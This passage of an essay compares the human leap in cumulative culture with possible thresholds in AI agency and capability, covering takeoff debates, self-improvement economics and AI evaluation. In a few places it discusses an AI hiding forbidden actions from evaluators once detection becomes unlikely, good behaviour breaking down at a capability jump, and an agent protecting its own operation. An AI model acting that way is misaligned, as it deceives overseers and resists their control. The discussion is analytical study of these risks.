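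Neither experiment shows the whole process of cumulative culture. In both, people invented the technique and trained the demonstrators, and no chimpanzee or bee had to improve the technique and pass the improvement on. The experiments therefore provide evidence about *l*, how well a group keeps a technique, but almost none about *d*. Bumblebees in cool climates could hardly accumulate anything in the wild, because their colonies die each year and the surviving queens may have had little chance to learn from experienced bees.

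Chimpanzees also fail to learn some techniques, even from repeated demonstrations. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary were given six kinds of social information about making and using sharp stone flakes, and none learned. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen adds that humans readily adopt behaviour that seems to serve no purpose, while chimpanzees mostly do not. Such a difference in inclination could change how much a group retains, even if its members are able to learn the same things.

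### From cumulative to open-ended

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) reject the claim that accumulation sets humans apart. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence offspring, and find cumulative change and accurate transmission in other species. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whales, whose songs evolve, spread between groups and become more complex over time.

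According to Morgan and Feldman, human culture is unique in being open-ended. Animal cultures affect a few kinds of behaviour, such as courtship and feeding, whereas human cultures keep extending to new ones, such as clothing and storytelling. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already described human culture as open-ended and treated open-endedness as something that can evolve.

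The equation captures part of this distinction. The group that levels off at 100 techniques has a cumulative culture, because its members build on one another's inventions, but only the third group's culture is open-ended. If whales and humans lie on opposite sides of such a threshold, their results could differ enormously even if their abilities differ only slightly. But the equation leaves out the range of activities a culture covers. Whale songs could grow more complex forever without leading to anything besides song.

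Open-endedness also describes how humans differ from other animals more precisely than it explains why. Perhaps no other animal can combine ideas from unrelated activities, which would be a threshold in mechanism. Or other animals may combine them, but too rarely, or in groups too small, for the results to last. Animal experiments so far cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they test whether animals learn a solution that people chose.

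### Three million years of stone tools

If a single change in the mind had set off the human leap, one might expect an abrupt change in what people made. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, measured the complexity of stone tools over that period. The tools stayed simple for more than four fifths of that time, until about 600,000 years ago, and then became much more complex. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that controlled fire, hearths, hafted tools and log structures also appear in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). Cumulative culture may therefore be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

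Toolmakers seem to have retained their craft throughout the long period when tools stayed simple. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, studied dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early tradition in which people struck sharp flakes from stones. They found no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge. If they are right, people preserved a technique for over a million years without improving it much, which suggests that improvement required more than faithful copying. However, later toolmakers could have reinvented such simple flakes after the knowledge was lost, and the record might look the same.

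The date of 600,000 years ago is also uncertain. Wood, fibre and hide rarely survive, so complex objects made of them could have existed earlier. And if researchers date cumulative culture from when tools became too complex for one person to invent, a slow increase in complexity will reach that point on some date even if nothing special happened then.

A popular alternative puts the leap much later. Evolving Thoughts' *Cultural evolution and population density* (2009) quotes Jared Diamond's claim that human history took off around 50,000 years ago in a "Great Leap Forward", which others have attributed to a change in the brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000), in *The Revolution That Wasn't*, argued that this picture came from looking mainly at Europe. They found that blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance exchange appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at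 different times and places rather than all at once.

Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will (2023) reviewed a further two decades of African evidence in *The Revolution That Still Isn't*. They also found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviour appeared, but they reject the idea of steady, continent-wide progress. Innovations came and went in different regions, with long periods in which little changed. Scerri and Will argue that population size and contact between populations played a large role in this pattern.

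Evolving Thoughts describes a similar explanation, in which people were fully modern by at least 160,000 years ago and culture expanded once populations became dense enough. This happened about 50,000 years ago in some places and 25,000 years ago in Australia. If so, people with the same abilities had very different cultures, as Henrich's account predicts. A single change in the brain would not easily explain the different dates.

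The archaeology also contradicts a model with constant rates. When *d* exceeds *l* by 0.01, a large culture doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,700 years. Over 600,000 years it would double about 350 times, which is absurd. For most of that time, gains must have barely exceeded losses, or groups must have lost much of what they gained. Even the increase that looks rapid in Paige and Perreault's record spans about 24,000 generations. It may have been a threshold in its consequences, but it was too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

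### Foresight as a cause and a product of culture

In *The Invention of Tomorrow* (2022), Thomas Suddendorf, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley propose that foresight is one of the abilities behind human culture. Someone who solves a problem by chance has little reason to keep the solution unless she expects to meet the problem again. If she does, she can keep the tool she used, refine it and show others how to make one. She can also practise a skill before she needs it. In the equation, foresight would raise *d*, because people would work on improvements that become useful only later, and lower *l*, because they would teach and rehearse what they might otherwise forget.

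Stone tools offer some indirect support. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* breaks the striking of a flake into goals and sub-goals, with four levels for the Oldowan method and six for the much later Late Acheulean method. The extra levels come from preparing the stone's edge before the blow. This preparation yields nothing until the flake comes off, so it counts as planning in the loose sense. But conditioned reinforcement can also teach a sequence in which only the last step is rewarded, and the toolmaker is preparing for the next minute rather than the next day. Tools that people carried a long way before using them would be better evidence, although apes sometimes save tools too.

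Apes that keep a hose overnight or for several days seem to have enough foresight to save a useful object. But they have not built up techniques over time, so this kind of foresight is not sufficient for cumulative culture. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley could reply that human foresight reaches further and, above all, that people tell each other about the futures they imagine. A hunter can then prepare for a danger that only his neighbour has faced.

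Culture in turn improves foresight. The six-year-old packing for her grandparents' house knows about swimsuits and weekends because other people told her, and calendars and lists help adults plan much further ahead. When a modern adult plans better than an ape, part of the difference may therefore be a result of the human leap rather than its cause. Comparing apes with very young children reduces this problem, but even children of two and a half have learned from other people all their lives.

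## From the human leap to a threshold in AI agency

Some writers on AI risk treat the human leap as a precedent. A species much like the chimpanzee came to dominate the planet, so an AI system much like its harmless predecessors might do the same. The argument has five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ modestly.
2. Humans and chimpanzees have vastly different effects on the world.
3. So some small improvement in the human lineage crossed a threshold.
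4. AI development will pass through a comparable point.
5. So the agency or power of AI systems will rise abruptly.

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated this argument in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky held that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by his colleague Nate Soares, calls the jump Soares expects in AI a "sharp left turn". He predicts that some team's system will begin to work well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex because these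 led to offspring, but people who understood the connection still invented condoms.

Thane Ruthenis goes further and argues that general intelligence is nearly binary. He thinks a mind either can or cannot form and use entirely new abstractions, and that only minds with this ability will develop language and culture. That would be a threshold in mechanism, but most of the five-step argument requires only a threshold in consequences.

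### How small the difference was

Nobody has measured the 95%. Yudkowsky's better evidence is that natural selection adds few genes at a time, so whatever separates us from chimpanzees must be fairly simple to specify. But a few genetic changes can make a large difference. The human brain roughly tripled in size, and the two-year-olds who matched chimpanzees on physical tasks scored twice as high on social ones. So the difference is small by some measures, but perhaps not by the ones that matter most for culture.

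Comparing chimpanzees with modern humans also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Chimpanzees are not our ancestors, and the species that came between our common ancestor and us, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Similarly, an ability can seem to appear suddenly when an evaluator tests an agent only at widely spaced skill levels.

Soares cites as evidence of a sharp break the fact that humans with machines far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But humans have flown for little more than two centuries, and they were probably fully modern at least 160,000 years ago. Whatever changed in the brain came long before these effects, and the gradual accumulation of techniques can explain the delay. The human leap is therefore decent evidence that a small improvement can cross a threshold beyond which the consequences are much larger, but much weaker evidence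 of a threshold in the underlying mechanism.

How abrupt the leap looks also depends on whether we measure it in years or generations. Yudkowsky notes that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to barely being able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolution. He infers that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by only a month, or even an hour. If 600 million years of animal evolution correspond to 15 years of AI development, 10,000 years correspond to about two hours. But 10,000 years are also 400 human generations. If each corresponds to one generation of AI models, and companies release two a year, the same transition takes 200 years. The history of apes gives no reason to prefer one of these conversions to the other.

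### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano replies to the fourth step in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for using technology, doing science or building up culture. Selection does not favor traits because they will benefit distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge. So a simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things might not happen for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along. If general intelligence is useful, they will build weak and clumsy versions as soon as they can, and usefulness will improve fairly smoothly.

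Yudkowsky answers that what evolution produced matters more than what it selected for. A brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, so there are designs in which a small change brings a large gain across many fields at once, and AI developers could find one too. He accepts that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when developers aim for it. He also finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a human, but he sees no reason to think it would stay weak for years once a company gave it a hundred times more computing power.

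This reply shows that abrupt gains are possible, but not that they are likely. Whether developers will find partly general systems first depends in part on why chimpanzees never developed advanced culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives three possible explanations and a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why chimpanzees lack advanced culture | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
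|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% | Some abilities could become useful abruptly, once others improve |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who aim for useful systems could avoid the delay |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | Developers could add new skills quickly once the prerequisites exist |

Copying shows how the first explanation could produce a sudden change, because a modest improvement in accuracy can double how long a skill lasts. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95%, it comes with the twentieth.

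Developers can also overlook good ideas. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that produced today's AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only 30% confidence that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. A comment on that essay, which appears in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, defends Christiano on the grounds that what matters is what is being optimised for, not whether humans are better optimisers than evolution. Even developers who miss a good idea are trying to make their systems useful. People can also make up for what a system can't do, so it may become useful gradually even if some of its abilities arrive suddenly.

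Christiano's reply works best for abilities that developers train and measure. Developers want systems that can work toward a goal for long periods without help, so by his reasoning this kind of agency should improve fairly smoothly. But he also says that evolution can change traits very quickly when it is not optimising them. Nobody deliberately trains a commercial AI system to hide its intentions, for example. If that ability came as a by-product of other abilities, his argument would give no reason to expect it to come gradually.

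In 2021 Yudkowsky had not yet seen an AI technology that was more general than the shallow systems of the time but less general than humans. Coding agents, which now do part of the work of AI researchers, look like such a technology, and this favours Christiano. It may not persuade Soares. Most of the early evidence he expected has already appeared, so he accepts that skeptics of his view may remain unconvinced until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he cannot yet specify those thresholds.

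### Knowledge that dies with its owner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap came when humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry anything forward. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. This calculation assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, which is a guess. But if the result were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about a hundred times faster.

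On this account, human brains improved smoothly, and the leap came from keeping a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss. Developers put much of their computing power into training one large model, which retains what it learns. They don't train a system for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the next design. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run.

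That may understate how much goes into experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The figure covers the whole company rather than one model. Even so, nine to one is far below a billion to one, so Pope's main point still holds.

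In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is only part of how knowledge grows. People also have to judge which ideas are good and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. An AI system can do something similar in mathematics if a program checks its proofs, but no program can check a military strategy or a business plan in the same way. Byrnes argues that AI systems able to generate ideas, judge them and build on them in any field could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

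In the growth model from the last section, Pope's argument is mainly about *l*, the share of techniques a group loses, and Byrnes's is mainly about *d*, the rate at which existing techniques lead to new ones. The experiments on chimpanzees and bumblebees did not test *d* either. Byrnes is right that low losses are not enough. But he also describes mathematicians whose judgement keeps improving as they work, which suggests that judgement comes in degrees. He does not rely on the evolutionary analogy himself, because he thinks it is a poor one for AI training.

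AI systems may also lose some of what they learn in a way that Pope's comparison leaves out. When Byrnes wrote, a publicly available model could build on its own conclusions only within a limited amount of text, unless developers trained it again. An agent that spent hours learning to use a company's software might have to learn it again the next day. An efficient way to keep and share what agents learn could produce a smaller version of the gain that Pope describes. Agents can already leave notes for later sessions, so they have probably achieved part of that gain.

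### Power without a new kind of agent

A sudden increase in the power of AI systems need not be the point at which they become agents. Chimpanzees and other apes already pursue goals, save tools and weigh evidence. If humans pulled ahead by building on one another's techniques, the leap expanded what existing agents could achieve. Soares describes the change he expects as intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which is closer to power than to agency.

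A defender can answer that long-range planning and shared goals are themselves a new form of agency. People in the Apollo programme worked toward one goal for eight years, and most of them never met the astronauts. No chimpanzee group does anything like this. Tomasello treats shared standards as a separate level of agency, and Bratman thinks that agents who settle their future actions in advance are a different kind of agent. If they are right, humans gained power because they became agents of a new kind.

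This is the best reply, and it is probably right about part of the leap, but the timing counts against a single threshold. Three-year-olds hold a partner to a joint plan without any technology. If that ability is as old as our species, it existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a flying machine. In the meantime, people developed writing, calendars and large organisations, which let them keep to longer plans with more partners. Long-range shared agency therefore seems to have grown along with culture, and partly because of it.

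Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect abrupt changes in behaviour that requires no new form of agency. He compares an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing with one that can conceal everything. The first bides its time and the second acts. Suppose that a forbidden action is worth 1 to a system if nobody notices, and that getting caught costs it 19. If *p* is the chance of staying hidden, the action is worth

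*p* − 19(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 95%. A system that improves from 94% to 96% would go from never trying to always trying, although its goals and its way of planning stay the same. Such a system must already have a goal, compare possible futures and hold itself back, so it was an agent before it crossed the threshold. Evaluators could still miss it if they looked only for forbidden actions.

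### AI research in the place of culture

Although Pope rejects the evolutionary analogy, he thinks AI systems could improve very quickly if they contribute to AI research. He expects progress to speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares such gains to writing, printing and digital networks, which let people preserve results so that each person has less to redo.

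In the growth model, AI systems could raise *d* by using existing methods to find new ones. However, they would be joining a human culture that already accumulates knowledge, so they could only speed up accumulation, not set it off again.

The length of each generation might matter as much as how far it improves on the last. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but grows if it leads to 1.001. The change is abrupt in a reactor because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A culture slightly above its threshold needed about 70 generations, or 1,700 years, to double. At two generations a year, the same doubling would take AI models 35 years. Being slightly above the threshold would therefore not by itself make AI progress abrupt.

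Cunningham and colleagues study a more demanding threshold. They ask whether AI systems could make progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help find further improvements. The result depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

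The table shows this for three hypothetical cases. In each, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year if sustained.

| Elasticity | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 20 | 194 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 70 | about 135,000 |

An observer could hardly tell the three apart after one year, as with the cultures in the last section. But a culture that crosses its threshold grows exponentially but no faster, as in the middle row. Nothing in human history shows that such a feedback loop must go beyond exponential growth and keep accelerating.

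Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

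Averaging over 16 points may hide how strong the feedback is now. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9%, it would be about 19% for the latest points, already above the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the same calculation gives about 9% for the latest points. In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

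Other evidence that the feedback is strengthening mostly concerns how much companies use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. The chart shows that researchers use agents far more than before, but it does not measure how much the agents improve the next model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

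The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a more direct comparison with cumulative culture. According to The Decoder, contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, each building on the last, with an average gain of about 4% per step. METR then let six AI models try to improve an advanced version, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots in an orchard and notes that several observers think they pick only the low-hanging fruit.

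An acceleration could also end. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help of this kind to cause "growth spurts" that end when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. Experiments that need scarce computing power could have the same effect.

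They also think an acceleration could stay narrow, because AI systems may become excellent at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at messier work. Like whale song, such a process would be cumulative but not open-ended. To repeat the human leap, AI progress would have to spread from one activity to another.

Even a broad acceleration need not be what first makes AI systems agents. A system would need a good deal of agency before it could run AI research with little human direction, because it would have to choose experiments, keep to one line of work for weeks or months, and drop it if the results were poor. Evaluators should therefore be able to study weaker research agents before the acceleration begins. But if people set the goals and choose the experiments, a system that only optimises programs could also speed up research, with much less agency.

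## How far comparisons with animals and children apply to AI

Studying weak AI agents helps only if the tests measure what evaluators think they measure. Psychologists who test animals have faced this problem for over a century, and people who test AI can learn from them. These psychologists have often found simple explanations for impressive behaviour, and have often seen animals fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

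### Clever Hans and the distracted dogs

In the 1900s a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof by following subtle cues that his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, see a similar illusion in programs that recognise objects in photographs. The programs can be more accurate than people, but they seem to rely mostly on textures and patterns, and their accuracy can collapse when somebody changes an image in ways a person cannot see.

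Researchers have also underestimated abilities because of how they tested them. In early tests of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects, an experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container behind something, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later work showed that they were following the container, and they did better on other tests. Voudouris and colleagues compare the dogs' failures to the trouble language models have with large sums. A model reads text in chunks called tokens, which may split a long number in awkward places. Splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve its arithmetic.

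A failed test does not prove that an AI system lacks an ability, just as the first tube tests did not prove that chimpanzees lacked one. But if researchers could excuse every failure, no result would count against an ability. Researchers usually address this by changing one feature of the test at a time and checking whether the result changes as each explanation predicts. This is easier with AI than with animals, because an experimenter can restart the same model a thousand times, so that earlier trials do not affect later ones. However, these runs are more like repeated trials with one raven than trials with many different ravens.

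The two fields can also share experimental tools. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* describes the Animal-AI Environment, a platform for giving programs, people and animals comparable tests. It also describes a study in which researchers gave learning algorithms the same puzzle-box states and actions as a cockatoo, to see which algorithm's progress most resembled the bird's.

### Language models in a rat's maze

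*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard laboratory tests for rats and mice into text and gave them to 13 language models. Each model saw a map made of typed characters and could step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. It had to work out the goal from rewards, and it could keep 500 characters of notes.

In the radial arm maze, for example, four of eight arms contain food, and the animal has to collect it all without entering any arm twice. In the shuttle box, the animal hears or sees a signal and has to cross to the other side before the shock. The table compares rodents with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with the leading commercial models.

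| Test | Rodents (approximate) | Best open-weight model | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial arm maze | 70% | 10% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Shuttle box | 70% | 95% | 10% to 40% for most |
| Average of all nine tests | 78.9% | 68.0% | 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 38%. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have beaten the rodents, but the comparison is rough because no rodent took these versions of the tests. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves, which show how they did after several sessions of training.

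The scoring also favours the models. For each test, Bugaud counted only the best result from three ways of drawing the map, with ten trials of each for nearly all the commercial models. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on all three maps would score about 90% by this method, because the best of three results tends to be a lucky one. Bugaud says that using one kind of map lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%.

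The text version of one test, the Morris water maze, may measure a model's reading rather than its spatial memory. In the original, a rat swims until it finds a platform it cannot see, and on later trials it has to remember where the platform was. The text version shows the platform as a symbol on the map, and a simple program that searched the map for goal symbols succeeded every time.

### Abilities that children acquire together

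A psychologist can safely assume that a child who can explain a plan in words also understands what people are reaching for, but such assumptions are much less safe with AI.

In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants seemed to expect the hand to go to the same toy rather than the same spot. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports a version in which adults and eight AI models that can interpret video chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. The adults were right 75% of the time, while four of the models scored 37%, 41%, 53% and 63%. Guessing would usually score higher than 37% on 100 trials, so the model with that score may have predicted that the hand would return to the same spot.

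The adults did as well when the moving thing was not alive as when it was, although infants in the original study were close to chance when it was not alive. The adults may therefore have used something other than the infants' understanding of goals, so the test is weak evidence about what the models lack.

*CogGym* (2026) is much broader, comparing 50 language models with people on 258 experiments in commonsense reasoning. On the text experiments, the best models' answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's judgements, while the judgements of one half of the people accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Newer and larger models came closer to people's judgements, but they improved considerably more slowly than on mathematics and coding.

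An AI agent's abilities can vary widely even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A person who could write that code could almost certainly learn to monitor a training run, but evaluators have to test an AI agent separately on each ability they care about.

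### Tests that the model may have read

Unlike a raven given the task with the stone and the box, a language model given the test about Sally's marble has probably been trained on many descriptions of it that include the right answer and an explanation.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details of stories used to test theory of mind. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she should think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. Current models are much stronger and may well get this right, perhaps partly because Ullman's stories are now public.

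Keeping tests secret helps. Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR, which measures time horizons, left most of its problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them. But a new puzzle may still resemble thousands of old ones. A child who has practised with keys and locks also has an advantage on a spoon test, but researchers can usually find out what she has practised. It is often impossible for them to find out the equivalent for a model trained on much of the internet.

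### Training is not childhood

Each new AI model is usually a different system with different training, so it is misleading to ask what age the latest has reached, as if successive models were one growing child. A larger or newer model may lack abilities its predecessors had. Bugaud tested four sizes of one open-weight model, and the second smallest did best, though its lead over the larger two could be chance. The shuttle box results are clearer, because most of the commercial models did far worse than the best open-weight one. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models may be more cautious about acting when they are unsure what brings rewards, so they learn the signal too late.

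Children learn continuously, and a child who burns her hand on a stove one day is more careful the next. A language model does most of its learning in training, so it starts a job partly like a child and partly like an experienced worker who can't remember yesterday.

### Planning without hunger

Animals make plans that help keep them alive. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* describes animal agency as balancing several competing goals over long periods. A mouse looking for food in a pantry has to avoid the cat and stop eating in time to get home. An AI agent is usually given one goal at a time by someone else. Bugaud's version of the lever-pressing test replaces the food pellet with a number, and Bugaud lists hunger among the things the test leaves out.

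The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is almost meaningless for AI. An agent that orders a customer's groceries for next week acts for a future need that it does not feel now, but it never feels hunger. It also does not have to overcome a present appetite, which is what makes the test hard for a thirsty child. An agent could come to protect its own operation because it cannot finish a task after somebody switches it off. Its wish to continue would then come from the task, whereas most animal goals come from the need to survive.

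Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its AI test tasks differ from real work. Few of the tasks involve scarce resources, very few punish mistakes, and none involve other agents. Wild animals such as mice face all three, so a long time horizon on these tasks does not show that an AI system could manage the same risks.

### The software around the model

A raven's memory, eyes and beak are parts of the animal, whereas evaluators use "AI agent" to mean a model plus software that controls what input the model receives, what actions it can take and what it can look up later.

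This software can change the result enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all solvable by people, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Bugaud found the same kind of effect in a much weaker model, whose average score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it had to choose at once.

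Memory is one reason these comparisons apply only partly to AI. *Seeking in Space* (2026) reports a test in which two models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku, explored a scene and then said where its objects were. They placed objects to within about half a metre while the pictures were still in their context, the text and images a model can use at one time. After the pictures dropped out, Terra gave a position for only 14.6% of the objects and Haiku for 47.2%, and their typical errors grew to 1.4 and 2.1 metres respectively. The models still had a written record of their movements but did not use it to keep track of what they had seen. When all the pictures stayed in context, both models located nearly every object.

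Whether these models can keep track of hidden objects may depend on the software they are used with. The model alone did badly, but a model with software that saved the pictures might do well. People also plan better with calendars and lists, so the difference between people and models is partly one of degree. But a new calendar does not usually raise a person's score suddenly from 63% to nearly 100%. Testing an agent with one set-up therefore shows only a little about what it could do with another.

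### Has AI planning grown by degrees?

METR's time horizons are the longest record relevant to this question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long human experts take to complete each task, mostly in programming, fits a curve to the agent's success rate, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, rather than how long the agent works.

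*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 4 minutes to 16 hours takes nearly eight doublings, or about one every five months.

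The recent values are very uncertain. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model fails very few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) changed its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3.5 hours, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

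The rate of growth seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an informal reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Such errors could plausibly put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

Results from autumn 2026 show continued but uneven growth. METR's latest update has longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR writes in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

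| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

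In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He uses companies' internal data to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, and somebody who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. The remaining gap is large, and Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual forecasts predict. If he is right, progress in planning real work has been slower than the chart suggests, but no more abrupt.

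Continuous progress in AI can look like a sudden jump to people who see only public models, just as the extinction of intermediate species left a misleading gap between apes and humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one could argue from public models alone for a single step up in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, but that the data look like a steeper slope when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

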